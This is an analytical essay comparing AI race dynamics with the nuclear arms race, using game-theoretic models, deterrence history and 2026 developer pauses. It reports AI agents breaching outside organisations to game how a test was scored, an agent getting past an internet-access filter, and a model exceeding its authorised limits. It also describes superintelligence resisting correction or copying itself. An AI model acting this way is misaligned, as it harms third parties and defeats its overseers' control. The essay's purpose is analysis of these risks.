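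The case that AI will meet diminishing returns starts from a curve much like McNamara's. Language models learn by predicting text, and researchers measure how far off the predictions are. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted an equation to this error. In their equation, the error falls towards a floor that no amount of computation can get below. With the best mix of model size and data, each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30 percent of the remaining error above the floor. The first increase therefore removes about 30 percent of the original excess, the second 21 percent and the third 15 percent.

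Customers pay for completed tasks, however, rather than for lower prediction error, and small reductions in error can matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of such tasks. At 99.9 percent it finishes 90 percent of them. In the targeting formula, each added weapon matters less than the one before because only one has to succeed. Here every step has to succeed, so cutting the error rate from one percent to a tenth of a percent lets the system take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Real systems can sometimes correct their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but the example shows how usefulness can keep rising steadily while reductions in prediction error shrink.

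The record so far fits this picture. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was much larger than its predecessor, but many users found the improvement modest for the price. By then OpenAI had found that it could gain more, especially in mathematics and programming, by training models to reason at length before answering. Increasing model size had begun to yield smaller gains, and the company shifted its spending to reasoning. Nuclear designers had similarly stopped making bombs bigger and made them more accurate instead.

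A shortage could stop the growth in computation even if no company thinks it has enough. At four- to fivefold a year, computation rises a thousandfold in about five years, and chip factories and power stations cannot expand at that rate for long. Investors may also lose patience if revenue falls behind. But a company that has run out of electricity still wants more computing power and will resume building as soon as it can. McNamara's argument, by contrast, gave him a reason to turn down missiles the country could afford.

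A reason to stop building is hard to find for AI because much of its value is relative. A submarine force that can destroy 50 cities can still do so if the enemy doubles its arsenal, provided the submarines survive. A model that was good enough to protect a bank last year may not be if attackers now have a better one. AI is closer to the contest to destroy the other side's missiles, in which each side needed more weapons as the other's force grew. Aschenbrenner and others who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage see an end point, since the first side to build it would need nothing more. But that end point gives no one a reason to stop before reaching it, and the prospect of an opponent getting there first is a reason to speed up.

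Autonomous weapons are the part of AI most like a nuclear stockpile, because states can count them, store them and wear down a defence by sending more. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, with the stated aim of offsetting China's advantage in numbers. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds. Ukraine built around two million drones in 2024, but people steered most of them, with software controlling at most the last stretch of the flight. The targeting formula applies to drones as well. If each drone has a 20 percent chance of getting through jamming and gunfire and destroying a vehicle, five drones have a 67 percent chance of destroying it and ten have an 89 percent chance.

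Total demand for drones is harder to cap than demand for city-destroying warheads was. Armies use up drones by the thousand, and the targets include the other side's drones, whose number has no natural limit. But drones go out of date quickly, which discourages stockpiling. A warhead built in 1980 could still work twenty years later, while in Ukraine new jamming methods have made some drones useless within months. An army may therefore do better to keep factories and programmers ready than to stockpile drones.

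## Trading safety for speed

A race can also make rivals build less carefully. Tests and safeguards take time, and a government or company that fears losing may skip some of them.

### Haste and accidents in the nuclear programme

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in secret at the University of California, Berkeley, to discuss the design of an atomic bomb. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion would fuse the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air, starting a reaction that would spread around the planet. Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reports that some of the physicists stayed worried until the first test, in July 1945.

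A fusion reaction could spread through the air only if it heated the gas faster than the gas lost heat. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), which is dated a year after the Trinity test. They took a deliberately high estimate of how often nitrogen nuclei would fuse at each temperature and compared the energy released with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. The losses were larger at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the air got hotter. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and that further work was highly desirable.

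*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the decision to go ahead with the Trinity test partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. But Germany had already surrendered by then. The hurry came from the war with Japan and from Truman's wish to have a result when he met Stalin at Potsdam the day after the test.

The physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but a later calculation about fusion was wrong. In March 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo expected a yield of about 6 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the yield, but it added a great deal, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

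The desire to be ready at a moment's notice caused other dangers. From about 1960, the Strategic Air Command kept around a dozen bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy all its bombers on the ground. In January 1961, one of these aircraft broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs of nearly 4 megatons each. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb completed most of the steps needed to arm it. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The flights continued until 1968, when another bomber crashed in Greenland and scattered plutonium over the ice.

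Commanders and presidents made similar trades when they decided who could fire the weapons. Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, in case they could not reach him. Stafford and colleagues note that he knew this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". Locks that prevented a warhead from detonating without a code reduced that risk but could delay its use in wartime.

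All of these dangers came from physics, faulty equipment or people. A bomb could fail to explode or explode by accident, but it had no aims of its own. It did not behave differently when engineers inspected it or resist when they took it apart.

### A race between careless teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the trade-off between safety and speed. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is s, the AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

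A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions raises a team's score in the race by at most one point, so when the maximum capability µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and reducing precautions gains little.

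Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. All of them then choose the same s. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. Against this it runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

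s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the precautions they take.

If every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team wins, but the runner-up limits how careful the leader can be. If the leader has safety s and the gap in capability is ∆, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − ∆ to overtake. Overtaking is then worth nearly s − ∆ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up gains by overtaking whenever s is greater than ∆/e, so the leader lowers its safety to ∆/e to stay ahead. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the gap were 0.6, the chance would be 40 percent.

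In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams take more care because they expect to win, while weak teams take more risks. The risks of disaster below are averaged over all the capabilities teams could be randomly assigned, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Maximum capability µ | Enmity e | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
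|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

Lower enmity (e) and a greater role for skill (µ) always reduce the risk or leave it unchanged. More teams usually raise the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team seldom beats four others.

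Surprisingly, a race is never more dangerous when teams don't know their positions, and it is often much safer. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether a risk is worth taking. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this condition, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. Laboratories can now forecast fairly well how much a model will improve with more computation, so they have lost much of that protection.

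Nobody can measure µ or e for real laboratories, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every unit of precaution reduces speed by one unit, which overstates the tradeoff for some safety work. Training models to follow instructions began partly as alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Companies have commercial reasons to do that sort of work. The model applies to precautions that customers don't notice, such as months of testing before a release.

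### When information and safety research help

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If two states have net scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m is what they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57 percent of the time if m is 1, 86 percent if m is 6 and almost always if m is 20. Greater decisiveness usually means more danger, since a small sacrifice of safety then buys a large improvement in the odds.

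Decisiveness can rise during a race as the problem becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a weapon. They then spent heavily and kept their work secret.

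Decisiveness also changes the effect of openness about capability. Two states that know each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and both relax, or find that they are close and cut their precautions to win. In one of the paper's examples, with high enmity, this openness is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own capability when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that.

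The paper's historical cases support its argument less well than its mathematics does. The missile gap illustrates how a claim to a large lead can speed up a rival that cannot check it. South Africa illustrates the safety of secrecy, since it assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990 without setting off a race. The space race illustrates openness between close rivals. After Sputnik, the United States hurried its own satellite, and the rocket exploded on the launch pad in December 1957. That failure endangered nobody in the Soviet Union, whereas the model is about disasters that harm both sides. The paper also gives only one case for each combination of openness and distance, so the cases illustrate the mechanism without testing it.

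Leading AI developers can at least study one another's released models. This partial openness is dangerous if self-improving AI can turn a lead of weeks into a permanent one, because m is then high and learning that a rival is close encourages recklessness. If rivals can instead catch up by copying, m is low and openness is likely to calm them. It is disputed which of these is true.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race in which states can wait. Each state learns more about the technology over time, by chance, until it knows enough to use the technology safely. Before then, it can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait, which gives the other state time to win.

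Research that makes the technology safer reduces the danger of each use but may lead states to use it sooner. In an example with one state ahead and fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions whenever the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent the state that is behind holds off, and above 20 percent the leader holds off too. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore moves both states from holding off to deploying, which raises the total danger. Further safety improvements lower it again. At high enmity, states are more willing to deploy in any case, so safety research is more likely to help.

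Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists might sometimes wait to share safety findings until the findings are good enough to reduce the danger substantially. This advice would be hard to follow because researchers rarely know when their findings have reached that point. It may also apply less to commercial AI, since companies are already deploying their systems widely.

The other result is that a race can become less dangerous when the state behind catches up. In the model, this happens when enmity is high and the state behind has a real chance of winning by taking risks. As *Safety Not Guaranteed* puts it, the laggard will then "cut corners to gamble for advantage". A state that has drawn level may hope to win without cutting corners, but one slightly behind may see no other way to win. When enmity is moderate, or the state behind is too weak to win by taking risks, a close race is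 the most dangerous kind, as is commonly believed. *Racing to the Precipice* does not find this effect because its teams make only one decision and cannot wait for a safer version.

If the United States slows China down, the effect on safety is therefore unpredictable. Export controls might leave Chinese developers so far behind that they have no reason to take risks with safety, or just far enough behind that they decide to. Reducing enmity is the safer policy, because it never raises the risk in either this model or the earlier one.

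In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over several fictional years, and choose how much to spend on capability, safety and security. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, which draws on 43 games run over four years, reports that races destabilised the play and that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players with strong incentives to compete. Players did reach agreements, but these were often fragile. The findings come from the experience of people who helped run the games rather than from a controlled comparison, and the designers' rules determined how dangerous it was to neglect safety. The games are therefore better evidence that officials and experts feel pressure to hurry, even when they know the danger, than that the danger is as large as the rules made it.

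### Whether a lead buys time for safety

In his 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of misaligned AI was a reason to go faster, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall et al.). When the systems became dangerous, he argued, the United States could use part of its lead to work on alignment, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

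The models give some support to the case for racing. When the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams (∆/e), so a wider lead allows more care. *Against racing to AGI* rejects racing but presents another argument for it. Alignment researchers may need advanced systems, both to study, because results from weak ones may not carry over, and to use as assistants. If so, slowing AI down would also slow alignment research, making the time gained less useful.

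A country that gets ahead in AI by skipping precautions has to use part of its lead to take them later. If it tries to get ahead by spending more, its rival may do the same, and both reach the same capabilities sooner with the gap between them unchanged. Even if alignment research needs the newest systems, researchers need time to study each one before the next is built, and a race shortens that time.

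It is also unclear who would use the lead to work on safety. Suppose the leading American company is six months ahead of China but only two months ahead of another American company. If it pauses for three months to work on safety, it is still three months ahead of China but one month behind its American rival. The national lead is useful for safety only if the American companies pause together, which would probably require the government to make them.

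Companies have also struggled to keep safety promises while competing. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on superintelligence alignment. It disbanded the team in 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* cites a report that the team never received that share. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). As the formula predicts, a company without a lead feels unable to take the precaution. This fits Aschenbrenner's view that leads make caution possible, but it also means that caution is least likely in a close race, which is when it is most needed according to most of the models.

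In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman use the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence to argue against it. Supporters of a race believe that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions must also expect a race to increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the system, and damage to liberal democracy. A system powerful enough to overwhelm a foreign army might also overwhelm the people who built it, or help its owners escape the checks of elections and courts. Their 2025 AI Frontiers article, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, compares this race to the nuclear one. The bomb gave the United States unmatched influence, but the arms race that followed led to the Cuban missile crisis,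 in which Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

The argument about loss of control has a gap. A powerful technology isn't necessarily one its owners can't control. Hydrogen bombs, for example, do nothing unless someone or something sets them off. To conclude that a decisive weapon would also be uncontrollable, Katzke and Futerman need the further claim that alignment is hard. Someone who thinks alignment is easy can accept both of their starting assumptions and still want to race, though a race leaves little time to check that belief.

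Rendall and colleagues doubt Aschenbrenner's plan for political reasons. He assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and could then either frighten China into accepting American safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. He also assumes that the US government would want to use its lead to improve safety, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. He feared permanent totalitarian rule by others, but an American monopoly on superintelligence could give the same power to a dictator at home.

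### A danger that bombs did not pose

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe three risks in an AI race. The first two, that a state loses to its rival or sets off a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The new risk is that people lose control of the technology altogether, in which case it would not matter much which country had been ahead.

Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that approximates what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Even good behaviour in training does not show why a system behaves well, because many different internal goals would produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour later. Tests may not show which goals a system has, since advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes act differently as a result.

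A system with the wrong goal could be dangerous without being hostile or conscious. Money, computers and other resources help with nearly any goal, and so does staying switched on. A superintelligence might therefore resist people who tried to correct it, whatever its goal. It could copy itself to other machines or persuade someone to help it. Nuclear engineers had years after Goldsboro to improve their switches. People who fear superintelligence doubt that they would get a second attempt, because it could resist correction in a way that a bomb cannot.

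Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would be seeking power by 2043. They also cite Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that same year and found it hard to be very confident either that such systems pose a large risk to human survival or that they pose none. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their answer shows that Fearon's objection doesn't make the danger unlikely, but it gives no reason to think the danger is likely.

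A race makes the danger worse because the least careful developer can decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five laboratories each judge separately whether a dangerous system is safe to run, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one runs it is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, even if all five are trying to be responsible. A 2020 study cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Most of those projects probably never had the computing power to matter, but advances in algorithms could again increase the number of serious competitors.

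Cold War officials accepted some risk of nuclear war to avoid losing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials in an AI race might similarly accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. The officials' reasoning is more alike in the two cases than the risk is, because Cold War leaders on both sides could still step back from a crisis, while leaders in an AI race would lose that option once a superintelligence had escaped control.

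### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The models predict that developers will accept more danger when they compete than they would without competitors. In 2026, AI systems caused real damage outside their test environments, and these incidents allow a first, rough check of how developers react.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The evaluation group METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that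 its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Rendall and colleagues treat the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly in pursuit of reward. It is good evidence of that but weaker evidence that such systems want power, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, and they attacked a target outside the test to do better in it. The leading developer's barriers also failed against systems far short of superintelligence. The damage occurred in testing, before any public release, which favours a version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which both the winner and the loser of a race can cause a disaster along the way. In that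 version, states take fewer precautions, because a state that takes them bears all of the delay but shares the safety benefit with its rival.

After the attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Both companies slowed down without waiting for an agreement with their rivals, which they should not do under the simplest model.

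Neither stopped for long, and on 3 September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that it classes as critical. OpenAI gave the full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, much like choosing the weaker but safer version in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute reported simulated tests that showed a reason for this restriction. The Institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, and Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

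In another incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The company then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. By the end of the month OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Competitors went ahead with their own models. Anthropic had released one on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September, with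 access restricted at first.

The shelved model is the strongest evidence from 2026 that a developer will give up speed for safety while its rivals press on. The earlier pauses may have delayed developers little, since two weeks is a short time even in this industry. OpenAI had commercial reasons for shelving the model as well as concern for humanity. Its agents had damaged another company, and a system that ignores its limits is hard to sell and exposes its maker to lawsuits. Stafford and colleagues found that competitors still cut corners when an accident would mainly hurt the one that caused it, but such accidents at least give a developer its own reasons for care. The dangers that worry Rendall and colleagues would affect everyone, and each developer would bear only a small part of the harm.

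## How deterrence worked between nuclear powers, and whether it could work between AI powers

Each nuclear government came to expect that attacking the other would lead to its own destruction, which was a stronger reason for restraint than the fear of accidents. Only one side had the bomb for the first four years of the nuclear age, and neither side had the forces that this expectation depended on until the 1960s.

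### The American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 to August 1949, but for much of that time it could not have fought a nuclear war at short notice. When David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, briefed President Truman in April 1947, the country had about a dozen bombs at most and none was ready to use. A trained crew needed about two days to assemble one. After the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning. Newspapers assumed the planes could carry atomic bombs, but the Air Force had not modified any of them to do so.

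By mid-1949 the American stockpile had grown to about 170 bombs. That May a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated what the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would achieve. They expected it to kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the Second World War and had kept fighting.

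The monopoly therefore gave Washington less leverage than it had hoped. Stalin went on installing communist governments in Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin for almost a year. The bomb may have discouraged him from going further, but this is hard to test because there is little evidence that he planned to.

Soviet spies helped shorten the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, weeks before the first test. Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old American physicist, separately passed on information about the same design, so Soviet scientists could check one spy's account against the other's. Their first bomb was a close copy of the American one. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but it still had to find uranium,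 build a reactor to turn some of it into plutonium, and extract the plutonium. Its first production reactor did not start up until June 1948.

### Why the United States did not attack

A state starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to be stronger later, and launches a pre-emptive attack because its rival seems about to strike. During the American nuclear monopoly, several prominent people argued for preventive war or threatening it. Early in 1946, General Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the ability of any country it wasn't allied with to make atomic weapons. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

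Some of the loudest calls for a preventive war against the Soviet Union came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his speech. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic plants within a week if he got the order.

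Truman did not attack partly because, as the Harmon committee's estimate shows, his own officers did not expect atomic bombs to win the world war that an attack would start. American intelligence also knew little about where the Soviet nuclear plants were. In April 1950 NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, rejected preventive war partly because it was doubtful that bombing would make Moscow give in, and partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

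American officials also thought their nuclear monopoly would last years longer, so they had little reason to risk a war. They learned it was ending only after it had ended. President Eisenhower raised the idea of preventive war again in 1953, in a note to his secretary of state that wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. He rejected it as policy the following year.

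The question came up again in 1963, when Kennedy's officials considered attacking Chinese nuclear plants and sounded out Moscow about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Each time, a nuclear power let a rival get the bomb although it could have seriously damaged the rival's programme.

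### Forces that could survive an attack

Two states with nuclear weapons do not automatically deter each other. In the 1950s most American and Soviet weapons depended on bombers parked at known airfields, where a surprise attack could destroy them. Whichever side struck first might have escaped the worst of the retaliation, so each had reason to worry that the other would attack out of fear of being attacked. Wohlstetter, who later criticized the idea of an arms spiral, became known for his work at RAND showing how exposed the American bombers were.

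A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States gained its most secure one in November 1960, when the submarine *George Washington* left on patrol with 16 Polaris missiles. An enemy would have had to find the submarine to destroy it. From 1962 the Air Force also put Minuteman missiles in concrete silos several miles apart, so that one warhead could not destroy two of them. The Soviet Union built hardened silos in the mid-1960s and had comparable missile submarines on patrol by the end of the decade.

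After that, a lead in numbers mattered much less. James Fearon explains the change in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Conflicts between great powers used to resemble wrestling matches, in which the stronger side could throw the weaker. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it.

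### What mutual assured destruction needs

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. To be deterred, the enemy must know about the forces that would survive. During the Cuban missile crisis, in October 1962, American ships dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, so the torpedo could not deter them from harassing the submarine. According to one officer on board, the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank, helped talk him out of firing it.

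In the 1980s the Soviet Union made the same mistake on a larger scale by keeping its Perimeter system secret from the United States, which it was meant to deter. Perimeter was a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation if an attack had killed the Soviet leadership.

A state that threatens to retaliate also has to know whom to retaliate against. Satellites could detect the heat of a missile launch, and for most of the Cold War an attack on either superpower would almost certainly have come from the other. Identifying the attacker gets harder as more countries put missiles on submarines.

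Warning systems sometimes gave false alarms. In November 1979 the American air-defence headquarters briefly believed that the Soviet Union had launched a massive attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles and reported the warning as false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the false alarm.

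MAD gave each side a strong reason not to start a war deliberately, but it gave much weaker protection against starting one by mistake. Survivable forces should have reduced that danger too, since a country with submarines at sea can wait to see whether an attack is real. But both superpowers kept many missiles ready to launch on warning, partly because more accurate warheads had made their silos vulnerable again.

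### Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder disarm or dominate all rivals. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons never came close to providing one. Those who expect superintelligence to provide one think it could remove even a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop missile defences, drones and destructive cyberweapons. They consider the speed of invention more important than any one weapon, because rivals would still be responding to one breakthrough when the next arrived. Bracken already sees submarines and mobile missiles becoming easier to find, and an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes how more advanced AI might detect a submarine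 by its wake or by tiny temperature changes in the water.

Fearon answers that superintelligence would have to make either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence possible, and he thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike must destroy almost all of a country's nuclear forces at once. Suppose a country has 200 submarines, silos, bombers and mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, and on average two survive. For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95 percent chance against each.

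The attacker could not test such a strike in advance. An air-traffic system improves because it runs every day, but a disarming strike would happen once, and thousands of sensors, weapons and people would all have to work. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the odds. The defender can also keep making the strike harder with decoys. The Modern War Institute essay points out that AI would help those who hide as well as those who search, for instance by steering swarms of underwater drones that imitate a submarine.

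The calculation assumes that each weapon fails or survives independently. A cyberattack on the command system could disable many at once, which makes it a more serious threat than better torpedoes. Fearon replies that nuclear states already keep much of their command equipment off outside networks and could isolate it more rigorously. The loss of communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links were restored.

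On missile defence, Fearon thinks the attacker has the easier task. An attacker can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into the United States, and a state that feared losing its deterrent might smuggle in small nuclear bombs. Fearon seems to doubt that AI would detect every such attempt, saying that this "would really be something."

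Fearon is convincing about a state that has already spread out and hidden its forces, but less reassuring about how a state would get through the period when its old protections are failing and it hasn't yet built new ones. He expects AI-designed weapons to take time to build too, since factories and armies change more slowly than software. That delay helps the defender only if it notices the danger early. Some of his countermeasures, such as a bomb hidden in a foreign city or a missile that no one can contact after launch, would also make an accident or a misunderstanding more likely.

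Leaders may act on fear of a first strike even if Fearon is right about the technology. He considers a premeditated first strike unlikely, but he accepts that both sides might come to fear one in an intense crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that a hidden cyberattack could disable a country's forces without its knowledge, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

### Four years of monopoly and a lead of months

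No AI developer has had anything like the four-year American nuclear monopoly. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. The leading American companies are even closer to one another. On 7 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 53 points on an index of general ability published by Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. SiliconANGLE reported that September that Xiaomi, a Chinese company, claimed 46.3 for its best model, which anyone can download. Points on this index do not convert neatly into months, and the index excludes unreleased models.

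A follower can catch up faster in AI than in nuclear weapons partly because theft gets it further. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a bomb design, but it still had to build a reactor to make plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model without repeating the training. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the RAND volume, expects other states to be limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running such systems. China could therefore steal the best model and still run far fewer copies of it.

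Whether a short lead is safe depends on how fast the leader is moving. Hendrycks and Khoja are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a developer that entered this phase six months before its rival would make five years' worth of ordinary progress before the rival began. That technological lead would exceed the one America had during its nuclear monopoly, but the developer would still have only six months to build any weapons.

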